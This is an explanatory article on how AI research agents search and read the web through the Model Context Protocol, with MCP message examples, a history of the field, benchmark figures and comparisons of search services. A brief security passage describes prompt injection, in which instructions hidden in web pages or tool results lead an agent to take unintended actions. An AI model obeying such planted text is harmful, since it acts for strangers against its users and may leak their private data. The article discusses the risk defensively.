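# Web search for AI research agents through the Model Context Protocol

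## What a research agent does with the web

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches, reads and decides what to do next before writing an answer or report. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and their knowledge is limited to what those collections cover. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 with training data that ended on September 30, 2024. The model needs outside sources for anything later, and web search is a common way to supply them. Many research agents reach search services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications find and call outside tools and data sources. The protocol carries the requests and results, while the agent chooses the queries, judges the results and writes the report.

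### From question to report

Suppose a user asks how the price of lithium-ion batteries has changed over ten years, and why. A research agent usually starts with a plan that splits the question into parts a search engine can handle, such as prices by year, the cost of raw materials and the growth of factories. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, the company's product also works out which sub-tasks can run at the same time and which have to wait for earlier results. The user can change the plan before the work begins.

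Some agents skip planning. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system that independent research groups can run on their own machines. An earlier design mixed reasoning and searching in a single loop without an explicit plan, and the model fell into repetitive sequences of requests that took longer and cost more. The developers then had the model write a plan first, as a data structure. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it explains why many designs make planning a separate step.

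Then the agent searches. A language model produces only text, so it cannot query a search engine by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. For a search, the call contains the name of a search tool and a query such as "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year". The application around the model reads the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can call the tool because the application has also given it a tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a description and the format of its input.

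A research agent needs very few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text.

The agent then chooses which results to open. *MuninAI*'s pipeline, which works mainly with scientific papers, collects roughly 100 candidates and selects 25 to 30 for full reading. It screens the abstracts in one batch, at about 200 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It can also keep a paper based on its abstract alone, and it records that it read only the abstract. Other agents sometimes rely on search snippets without opening the pages. Yu and colleagues attributed 20 failures to this when they ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100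 tasks from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts.

To open a page, an agent fetches it and converts it to text that a model can read, a process called page extraction. Extraction sometimes fails. In the BrowseComp runs of MiroThinker-30B, an open research model, websites' defenses against automated visitors accounted for 392 of 4,666 steps (about 8%), while dead links accounted for none. An agent may therefore miss a source that a person could open in an ordinary browser, and its report may not show that the source is missing.

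Everything the agent reads has to fit into its context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Dozens of long pages can fill it, so some agents take notes. In *MuninAI*, each note has fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quote, the reference and the relevant sub-question. A note on batteries would hold a price, the unit (dollars per kilowatt-hour), the sentence that gave the price and the source. Google instead relies on a window of 1 million tokens and a system that retrieves material from earlier in the session.

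The agent checks its notes for what is still missing and searches again. If a page attributes the fall in prices to a change in battery chemistry, the agent can search for that change next. This repetition makes up most of the work. MiroThinker-30B averaged 42 to 62 steps per task across four benchmarks. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and 250,000 input tokens and costs $1 to $3. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes.

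Many of the steps go wrong without ruining the result. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, only 28% of MiroThinker's steps were free of technical errors, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. It often used the wrong tool, for example by typing a web address into a search box, and then corrected itself. On BrowseComp, which is much harder, 75% of its steps were free of such errors, but only 17% of its answers were correct. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, these figures don't show that errors are harmless, but they do mean that a log with few errors is poor evidence of a correct answer.

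The agent must also decide when to stop searching, and models differ widely in this. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify errors in runs on XBench-DS, a benchmark of searches that need repeated reformulation. By its classification, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs, against one for MiroThinker. GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the questions correctly and MiroThinker 73%. The classification was strict. GPT-5 found only 19 GPT-5-mini runs free of error, so at least some of the runs it marked as stopping too early still reached the right answer.

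Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations linking statements to their sources. A citation's usefulness depends on its provenance, the record of which page and passage the statement came from. A bare web address after a paragraph on battery prices may lead to a forty-page document without showing the reader where to look. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system that keeps track of sources by giving each one an identifier computed from its web address and tagging every extracted snippet with it. The system keeps these identifiers through each round of merging and turns them into a bibliography in the last step.

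This preserves the connection to the page, but it cannot ensure that the final sentence keeps the page's meaning. *MuninAI* lists three steps at which information can be lost: from quote to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document.

### One search, one agent or several

The simplest way for an assistant to use the web is to run one search, put the results into the model's context window and have the model answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it suits a question with a short answer on an easily found page. For the battery question, it might find a page with a recent price, but unlike a research agent, it could not use that page's explanation to start another search.

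A single research agent chooses each action based on the previous results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI across the research process, finds that such systems increasingly share one pattern: plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize.

A deep research system is a product or open-source program in which one or more research agents produce a long cited report. Some use one agent throughout. Others divide the work, and the design by Câmara and colleagues is a clear example:

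- The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, writes a list of tasks. Each has a search query and a description of what to look for.
- Reader agents work in parallel through batches of documents and extract snippets with their source identifiers.
- An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a short report, removes duplicates and brings out conflicts.
- The orchestrator compares these short reports with its plan and either issues new tasks or calls a writer agent, which produces the full text with citations.

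The names of the roles vary. Anthropic's Claude Research has a lead agent, several search agents and a citation agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

The main argument for using several agents is that each has its own context window. Anthropic's engineers, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describe search as compression, in which each agent explores one aspect of the question and passes only the most important material to the lead agent. *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) adds that a single agent loses consistency over long tasks, and that smaller sub-tasks limit the spread of errors. However, every handover adds another summary, and if a reader agent drops a qualification, it will not reach the writer unless someone goes back to the page.

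Dividing the work among roles also does not guarantee quality, because each role depends on its written instructions. Câmara and colleagues tested their system on 50 computer science questions, with scores from 0 to 1. It scored 0.513 with one-line instructions, 0.667 with instructions that experts had refined for more than a year, and 0.705 with instructions that an automatic method developed from the one-line version. The test was small, and GPT-4.1-mini did both the research and the grading. Still, the gap between the lowest score and the other two is large, given that the roles stayed the same.

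### A short history

Most of this loop already existed in 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could issue one command at each step, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was a written summary. When it quoted a passage, the software stored the extract with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and these references.

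WebGPT's training used about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Human raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the demonstrators 56% of the time. During training, the references in the answers let raters judge accuracy without researching each question themselves.

WebGPT's commands were specific to one experiment. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a general method for developers, called function calling. Developers describe a function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data, and the model replies with a request in that structure. OpenAI had already begun testing plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. Function calling and plugins made tool calls ordinary software practice, but they followed OpenAI's format, so a developer who wanted the same search tool in another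 company's assistant often had to build a new connector.

Anthropic released MCP on November 25, 2024 because, as it wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom implementation. With MCP, the owner of a data source builds one server, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it. The announcement listed ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and similar systems, so the initial emphasis was more on company data and programming than on web research.

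Google and OpenAI released their research products separately, less than two months apart. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced Google's on December 11, 2024. It drafted a plan for the user to approve, searched repeatedly and wrote a report with links. OpenAI's followed on February 2, 2025. According to *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), the company trained the model on difficult browsing problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The model learned to plan a long series of steps and to backtrack. A report took 5 to 30 minutes.

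On December 9, 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, which had created MCP, contributed it to the new foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block were the other founding contributors. OpenAI's deep research could connect to any MCP server from February 10, 2026, and Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, announced the same capability for Google's research agents on April 21. The protocol's maintainers rebuilt it in July 2026.

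### What people disagree about

The large companies have adopted the protocol, but the best way to connect an agent is still unsettled. A shared protocol saves work when many applications need many tools. A research agent may need only a search tool and a page reader, which its developer can call directly. In that case, whether the protocol is worth its overhead depends on how often the tools or the model will change.

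OpenAI promised reports with clear citations that users could easily verify, but warned in the same announcement that the system sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumor and often failed to convey uncertainty. A reader needs to know both that a cited page exists and that it supports the sentence, because an agent can cite a real page that doesn't support its claim.

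OpenAI reported that its model passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. But in their error analysis, Yu and colleagues found that although MiroThinker searched persistently on BrowseComp, poor queries were the main failure in 47 of 100 tasks. More searches with the same poor queries would not have helped much in those tasks.

Security divides opinion because an agent has to read pages that strangers wrote. OpenAI warned in 2023 that text returned by a tool could cause a model to take unintended actions. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when a model wrongly treats text in outside content as instructions. In 2026, Google applies safety filters but still warns developers that its agent may process malicious pages, and it urges caution in combining web access with sensitive internal data. It is an open question whether better filters would be enough or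 whether agents that browse should have no access to private data.

Finally, the tests are in dispute. Yu and colleagues object that scoring only the final answer hides faulty research when that answer happens to be right. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* suggests that, in comparisons between companies, gaps in published scores probably reflect whether testers ran a model on its own or inside its maker's software. Outsiders often cannot check the results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, a broader group than web research agents. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

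## How the Model Context Protocol carries a search

A model writes tool calls in its developer's format, and the application using the model translates them into MCP messages. Version 2026-07-28 of the protocol replaced version 2025-11-25, and a program written only for one version can't work with a program written only for the other.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The AI application, called the host, creates one client for each server it uses. The client communicates with that server through the protocol. A research agent that searches both the web and a company's files might therefore have one host, two clients and two servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs. The queries sent to a search server can still reveal much of what a user is working on.

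The messages are written in JSON, a common text format for data, and follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard for calling functions in another program. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a request has an ID, a method such as `tools/call`, and usually some parameters. The response repeats the ID and contains either a result or an error. A notification has no ID and gets no response, so it suits progress updates.

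MCP has two standard transports, or ways of moving messages. With stdio (standard input and output), the server runs as a process on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the client. It can still search the web by contacting an online search service. With HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, the server runs separately at a single web address, and the client sends each request there as a separate HTTP POST. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream that can carry progress updates before the final result. One object is enough for a quick search, but a tool that reads 30 pages can use the stream to report its progress.

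A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. The model chooses when to call a tool. The application decides how to use a resource, which the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes as data with its own identifier, such as a file. Prompts are instruction templates, usually for the user to choose from. Web search is normally a tool, because the model has to write a new query each time. A server can provide a tool that fetches web pages or offer a page itself as a resource.

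### A search and a fetch, message by message

Suppose an agent is researching the battery question, and its host connects over HTTP to a server with two tools, `web_search` and `fetch_page`. The tools and web pages here are invented, but the messages follow version 2026-07-28. First, the client requests the list of tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
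    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the client's optional abilities, of which this client has none. Every request must include both fields, and the later examples omit them only to save space. The server replies with its tool definitions:

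```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "web_search",
        "description": "Search the web for pages on a topic",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["query"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "fetch_page",
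        "description": "Return the text of one web page",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "url": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["url"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The host gives these definitions to the model. If the host is connected to two servers that both offer a tool called `search`, it also needs to tell the two tools apart, for example by adding a prefix to each tool's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises against using the servers' own names for this, because two servers can have the same name.

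The model picks the search tool and writes a call. The exact format depends on the model's maker, but the content amounts to this:

```json
{
  "name": "web_search",
  "arguments": { "query": "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year" }
}
```

The client puts the call into an MCP request and sends it:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
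MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: web_search

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "web_search",
    "arguments": { "query": "lithium-ion battery pack price per kWh by year" }
  }
}
```

The server then queries its search service. MCP plays no part in this step. The server uses the search service's own format, often with an account key that the agent never sees, and its developer has decided how many results to keep and how much of each to return. It sends them back under the same ID:

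```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Pack prices by year | https://example.org/packs | Prices fell in most years, largely because..."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the model's context window. So far, the model has only a snippet that breaks off before the reason. It can open the page with a second call:

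```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_page",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://example.org/packs" }
  }
}
```

If the fetch succeeds, the result has the same form as before, with the page's text in place of the snippet. If the website refuses the request, the server can return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
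    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "example.org refused the request. Try another source." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

Here `complete` means only that the exchange has finished, while `isError` shows that the tool failed. Clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can try something else. If the requested tool doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error instead of a result, because a model is less likely to be able to fix that kind of problem.

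These error rules help only when the server detects a failure. Some websites show automated visitors a page that tests whether they are human. A poorly written server could return that page's text as a normal result, and the message would still be valid. The agent would then have to notice that it hadn't received the article.

### What changed in July 2026

The example would have started differently under the previous version, where the client had to open a connection formally before its first search. The changes that matter most to a search server are:

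| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | `initialize` handshake | No handshake |
| Session identifier | `Mcp-Session-Id` header, if the server assigns one | None |
| Protocol version and client capabilities | In the handshake | In every request |
| Server capabilities | In the handshake | Available through `server/discover` |
| Information for routing | In the message body | Also in HTTP headers |
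| Reuse of tool lists | No expiry time | `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` |
| Memory between calls | Can depend on the session | Explicit identifier in the arguments |
| Server needs more input | Server sends its own request | Client repeats the call with the answer |
| Long jobs | Experimental core feature | Tasks extension |
| Broken response stream | Client can resume it | Client must start the request again |

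Large services run many copies of the same server. Under the old version, a session identifier tied the client to the copy that had issued it, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes how each request had to reach its session's state. Most web searches don't depend on the previous one, so this added work for little benefit. Any copy can now handle any request, so when a deep research system has several reader agents fetching pages at once, an ordinary load balancer can spread their requests across many machines.

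In exchange, every request repeats the version and capabilities. This adds little traffic, and the fields don't need to enter the model's context window, but they are easy to forget. The sample search request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement omits both mandatory `_meta` fields, so a server that follows the specification must reject it. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* shows the same search with the fields included.

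If a server doesn't support the requested version, it returns an error listing the versions it supports, and the client can try again. A client can also check the supported versions in advance by calling `server/discover`, which every server must support. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) allows the reply to include written guidance for the model. A search server could use this guidance to advise agents to open a page before relying on its snippet.

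An older client or server can work with a newer one if at least one of them supports both versions of the protocol. The compatibility table in the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) shows that a client with only the new version fails with a server that has only the old one, and vice versa. A developer who wants an agent to reach older search servers therefore has to keep the old handshake in the client.

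#### Routing and caching

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers let network equipment identify a tool call without opening the message body. An operator could use them, for example, to allow more searches than page fetches per minute. The Agentic AI Foundation says a counter based on two headers can limit how often each customer calls each tool. The server must reject a request whose headers don't match its body, because otherwise a call to one tool could pass through labeled as a call to another.

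A server can also have the client copy selected arguments, such as a region, into headers. Equipment between the client and the server can read these headers, so the specification warns against putting passwords or personal data in them, and search queries can be just as private.

The `ttlMs` field sets how many milliseconds a client may treat a reply as fresh, and `cacheScope` controls whether different users may share the stored copy. In the example, the client could reuse the tool list for an hour. Servers should also list their tools in a consistent order, which helps the host reuse text that the model has already processed. However, the official Python software described in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* sets `ttlMs` to zero by default, so developers have to choose a longer time to benefit from caching.

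These fields apply to lists, resources and `server/discover`, but not to the results of `tools/call`. To indicate how long its results remain useful, a search service has to define its own field.

#### State and questions to the user

Some tools depend on earlier calls. A server might keep a browser open so that an agent can log in, follow a link and read a page. In the new version, the first call returns an identifier, such as `browser_7f2c`, and the model includes it in later calls. The server should check on every call that the user has permission to use that browser.

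The Model Context Protocol maintainers argue in their post on the release candidate that this often works better than a hidden session because the model can pass identifiers between tools. They give no measurements. The design depends on the model copying the identifier correctly and on the host keeping it in the context window, which may be difficult in a long research task.

Sometimes a server needs information from the user before it can finish. For example, it might need approval to search a paid archive. It can return a result like this:

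```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "archive_fee": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "This archive charges $2 per search. Continue?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approved"]
        }
      }
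    }
  },
  "requestState": "k93-encrypted-state"
}
```

The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with a new ID, the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`. Any copy of the server can then continue, because the request contains everything it needs. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) calls this exchange a multi round-trip request. A server may use it only if the client has declared that it can handle that type of question, and the server can't assume it will get an answer, because a research agent running overnight, for example, may have nobody to ask.

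The final format differs from the one in the May release candidate post, which used the value `inputRequired`. Clients must treat an unknown result type as invalid, so a server built from the earlier example could fail with a correct client.

The maintainers also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. A page-extraction server that uses sampling to summarize pages should switch to calling a model provider directly. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

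#### Long jobs and broken streams

Under the old version, a client that lost its connection during a streamed response could reconnect and resume. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* removes this option. If the stream breaks, the request is lost, and the client must send it again with a new ID. The server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop working on the request.

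Repeating a two-second search wastes little time, but repeating a request to a tool that has spent ten minutes reading pages could mean starting over. The user might also pay another search fee, because the second request's new ID doesn't identify it as a repeat. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published before the revision, warned that the protocol left it to developers to ensure that repeating an operation would be harmless.

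The Tasks extension suits jobs of this length, such as producing a whole research report through a single tool. The server can reply to `tools/call` with a task identifier instead of keeping the client waiting. The client then checks progress with `tasks/get`, supplies more information with `tasks/update` or stops the job with `tasks/cancel`. If a progress check fails, the client can make another without restarting the research. Both sides must support the extension, and the server determines which calls become tasks.

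### What a result can hold

The search in the example returned only text, but a tool can return several types of content:

- **Text, images and audio.** A page-extraction tool could return an article's text along with an image of its price chart.
- **Resource links.** These point to data that the client can fetch later, so a search tool can return ten links without the text of ten pages.
- **Embedded resources.** These contain the data itself together with its identifier.
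- **Structured content.** This is JSON data for software to process, such as a list of prices by year. For compatibility with older clients, the server should also include the same JSON as text.

Text, media and resources can have three optional annotations, which the client can ignore. `audience` indicates whether the content is for the user, the model or both. `priority` ranges from 0 to 1, and `lastModified` gives the time of the last change.

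A tool definition can also include an output schema, which sets the format of the structured content. If it does, the server must return structured content that matches the schema, and the client should check that it matches.

### Where a source's details can go

To cite a source well, an agent needs its address and usually its date and the relevant passage. The final specification has some places for these details, but none is mandatory for every result:

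| Detail | Where it can go | Must the server supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `uri` in a resource link or embedded resource | Only if it returns one of these |
| Date | `lastModified` annotation | No |
| Passage | Text, with no dedicated field | No |
| Any of these | Structured content | Only if the tool's output schema makes it mandatory |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema requires a resource link to have a name and a `uri`, and the list of changes for July doesn't alter this. However, a search tool doesn't have to return resource links, and a paragraph of text without any source is also a valid result.

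Even when there is a `uri`, it may not be an ordinary web address. The resource rules recommend an `https://` identifier only when the client can load the page from the web itself. A server that must fetch the page for the client should use a different scheme. The agent might then receive an identifier that a reader can't open in a browser, so the agent would need the original address from another field.

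The date has a similar weakness, because `lastModified` records when the resource last changed, which may be long after its publication. An old article could look new after a spelling correction. An agent comparing battery prices needs to know which year each price refers to, and the year often appears only in the text.

The most reliable option is for the developer of a search tool to define the fields and make them mandatory. An output schema could look like this:

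```json
{
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" },
      "published": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
      "passage": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["url", "published", "passage"]
  }
}
```

This schema allows `null` for `published` because many pages have no clear date, and a server that had to give one might supply a wrong one. The July revision also lets a server return the results directly as a list, while the old version allowed only an object at the top level.

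With this schema, the host can store each passage with its address before the model starts summarizing. But the schema only checks the form of the data, so a server could attach a passage to the wrong address and still pass. Developers also choose their own field names, such as `url` or `link`, so the host may need separate code for two search servers to produce the same kind of citation, even if both follow MCP.

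MCP has standard fields for tracing requests, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which let a developer follow one search from the host to the server and on to the search service. Their values follow World Wide Web Consortium formats, and tools compatible with OpenTelemetry, a system for recording what software does, can display the resulting trace. The trace can show which call was slow or failed and can help locate the call that returned a page, but it can't show which sentence in the page supports a statement in the report.

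### What the protocol does not guarantee

MCP checks the format of messages and data, but a false claim in a correctly formatted result still passes every check. The server reports its own name and version, and the protocol doesn't verify them, so they offer no assurance either.

The protocol also can't guarantee that a page is up to date. The `ttlMs` field tells the client only how long it may reuse the server's reply, so a server could validly return a three-year-old copy of a page and mark the reply as fresh for the next minute.

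Under the specification's safety rules, servers must check the inputs to their tools and sanitize the outputs, and clients should check results before passing them to the model. But the tools page doesn't define what sanitizing a web page involves, and a harmful instruction can look like ordinary text. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

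The agency also found that many MCP implementations keep only minimal logs or none. The specification recommends but doesn't require that clients log tool use. If the host doesn't save the text that a tool returned, a reader who later doubts a citation can only open the live page, which may have changed since the agent read it.

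## What search and page-extraction services return

MCP defines the format of a search result, but the server supplies the content, usually from a commercial search service. That service determines which pages it indexes, how it ranks them and how much of each page it shows.

### Four kinds of service

| Kind of service | What the agent sees | What the service has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Search with its own index | Ranked addresses with snippets or longer passages | Which pages to store, when to revisit them, how to rank them and what to quote |
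| Search that forwards queries to another engine | That engine's results, often in a new format | Which engine to ask and which parts of its results to keep |
| Page extractor or crawler | The text of one page, or of many pages on a site | Which parts of a page count as content and where to cut them off |
| Answer service | A finished answer with sources | Everything from the search queries to the conclusion |

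Brave, which also runs a public search engine, has its own index. A package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, runs on the user's computer but sends its queries to an outside search provider. If a page is missing from the package's results, the agent can't tell whether the provider never indexed it or the package left it out.

An answer service saves the agent the most work, but an agent that copies the answer and its sources into its report is citing pages it hasn't read. Opening those pages to check them takes up much of the time the service saved.

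### Five search services

Most web search servers have one tool that returns ranked results and another that returns a page's content, according to Parallel, a search company. The server described in Parallel's documentation goes further and covers several kinds of service at once:

- `web_search` returns search results. It uses a fast mode unless the developer chooses another.
- `web_fetch` returns a page's content, either as excerpts or in full.
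- `web_research` returns a finished answer and an identifier that the agent can use for follow-up questions.
- `web_decisions` takes up to 100 questions, searches for evidence and returns answers in a set format with sources. It can also refuse a question.
- `image_search` returns the address and title of the page where each image appears, but doesn't describe the image.

The developer can also lock some settings so the model can't change them, for example to exclude Reddit from every search. Parallel warns that strict limits on sources can make results worse. An agent that doesn't know about such a limit may conclude that no evidence exists when the server has filtered it out.

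Brave's server offers ordinary web results through `brave_web_search` and text chosen for language models through `brave_llm_context`. By default, the second tool selects its text from up to 20 search results, according to its listing on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. The tool also accepts a country, a freshness filter and "Goggles", which are custom rules for re-ranking results. Version 1 of Brave's server returned encoded image data along with image addresses. The encoded data slowed the response and filled the context window, so version 2 dropped it.

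Exa, Firecrawl and Tavily let developers choose how much work the service does. According to its published test settings, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had Exa highlight passages in each page, set Tavily's search depth to "basic", and turned off Firecrawl's option to scrape pages during a search.

#### How much the choice matters

To compare services, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same agent the same questions and changed only the search service. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and had up to 25 turns per question. The score is the average of three tests, which cover questions with lists as answers, hard-to-find facts and general factual knowledge. These are some of the results from August 2026, including later additions from Artificial Analysis:

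| Search service | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (medium) | 80 |
| Parallel (advanced) | 75 |
| Brave (LLM context) | 75 |
| Exa (auto) | 74 |
| Firecrawl | 73 |
| Tavily (basic) | 66 |
| Brave (web search) | 65 |
| No search | 33 |

Using any of these services helped far more than choosing one over another. But Brave's two products scored 10 points apart, so how a company presents its results can matter as much as which company supplies them.

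Better results can also reduce the number of tokens the model uses. With Parallel's advanced mode, the model used about 169,000 tokens per task, compared with 339,000 in basic mode. The searches cost slightly more, but the total cost fell from $0.11 to $0.084 per task. Exa's fast mode answered each query in 0.91 seconds instead of 2.10, but the model made more searches, used more tokens and scored 68 instead of 74.

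Rankings like these go out of date quickly. By November 27, scores on Artificial Analysis's public table ranged from 68 to 86, and the firm had tested 27 products from 14 companies.

The test also leaves out the services' own page extraction and their reliability, both of which matter to a research agent. All the services in the table above shared one page reader, so Firecrawl's own page extraction did not affect its score. When a search service returned an error, the testers repeated the request until it worked, so a service that often fails or limits requests could score as well as a reliable one.

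### OpenAI's search-and-fetch pair

A company can build an MCP server that lets ChatGPT research the company's documents. OpenAI has specified which tools such a server should offer.

Under the original rule, described in OpenAI's *Deep research*, the deep research models in OpenAI's API worked only with MCP servers that had a `search` tool and a `fetch` tool. The `search` tool took a query and returned results, and the `fetch` tool took an ID from those results and returned the document. OpenAI shut these models down on July 23, 2026.

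The current rules are looser. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* says that a server "should implement" both `search` and `fetch` to work with ChatGPT's deep research and with company knowledge, which searches an organization's own sources. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* adds that company knowledge can also use other tools if the server marks them as read-only. In developer mode, a server needs neither `search` nor `fetch`, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. Some guides are still stricter, including the one for FastMCP, a framework for building servers, which warns that outside developer mode ChatGPT rejects any server that lacks either tool.

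In the present format, a search for battery prices could return this structured content:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "id": "report-17",
      "title": "Battery pack prices",
      "url": "https://example.org/packs"
    }
  ]
}
```

The model then calls `fetch` with the ID and gets the document:

```json
{
  "id": "report-17",
  "title": "Battery pack prices",
  "text": "Pack prices fell in most years...",
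  "url": "https://example.org/packs",
  "metadata": { "published": "2026-03-04" }
}
```

The required search fields don't include a snippet, so the agent may have to choose documents by their titles alone. This makes it harder to pick the right one, though it also makes it difficult to cite a document without opening it. `fetch` takes an ID rather than a web address, so the agent can't use it to follow a link between documents unless the server can turn that link into an ID.

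ChatGPT creates a citation only if the `url` field contains an address. The `metadata` field is optional and has no fixed contents, so a server that follows the format can still leave out the date.

If a file has no readable content, OpenAI's sample server returns "No content available" as the document's text, together with a title and an address. This failure can look like a source because the result is valid, and ChatGPT could cite it without having read anything from the file.

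### Search tools built into model APIs

Developers can also use a search tool that the model's provider runs. They turn it on in their request to the model and don't need an MCP server. The tools of OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they let the developer see:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the search | Usually the queries, plus pages opened and searches within pages | The query and a list of results |
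| Information about sources | Addresses of all pages consulted, on request | Address, title, age and encrypted content of each result |
| Information in a citation | Address, title and position in the answer | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the source |

The list of pages the model consulted is often longer than the list of citations, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. A developer can use the list of consulted pages to find those the model didn't cite, but it doesn't show which passages the model read.

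Anthropic's citations include a quotation of up to 150 characters, which makes them easier to check, but the quotation may end before an important qualification. Developers receive the rest of the search content encrypted, so they can't tell from an ordinary log what the model read.

Anthropic's newer versions also let Claude write and run code that filters search results before they enter its context window. This saves space, and Anthropic says in *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* that it improves performance on complex searches. But code written to find prices, for example, could discard a note explaining that the prices are estimates.

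OpenAI lets developers limit a search to as many as 100 websites, or block as many as 100. They can also choose a low, medium or high "context size", which affects how much text from the results the model receives but doesn't guarantee a particular number of sources. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, the tester rhyannonjoy got 12 sources at every context size in all three runs.

The same model may find different sources for the same question depending on which cloud platform it runs on. OpenAI's models search Amazon's own index and stored pages by default on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, but use Bing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

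### From web page to text

Some services extract a page's text when the agent opens it, while others extract it earlier and keep a copy. Extraction usually has five steps, and each can lose some of the page's content.

1. **Fetch the page.** The extractor requests the page's code from the website. It may receive an error, a login form or a test for automated visitors instead of the article.
2. **Run its scripts.** Many pages load their main content through scripts after the first response. An extractor that doesn't run them may see only a heading and an empty frame. Running them takes longer, and text behind a "show more" button may still be missing.
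3. **Remove navigation.** The extractor tries to keep the article and drop menus, advertisements and footers. It has to guess which is which, and websites sometimes put important notes outside the main article.
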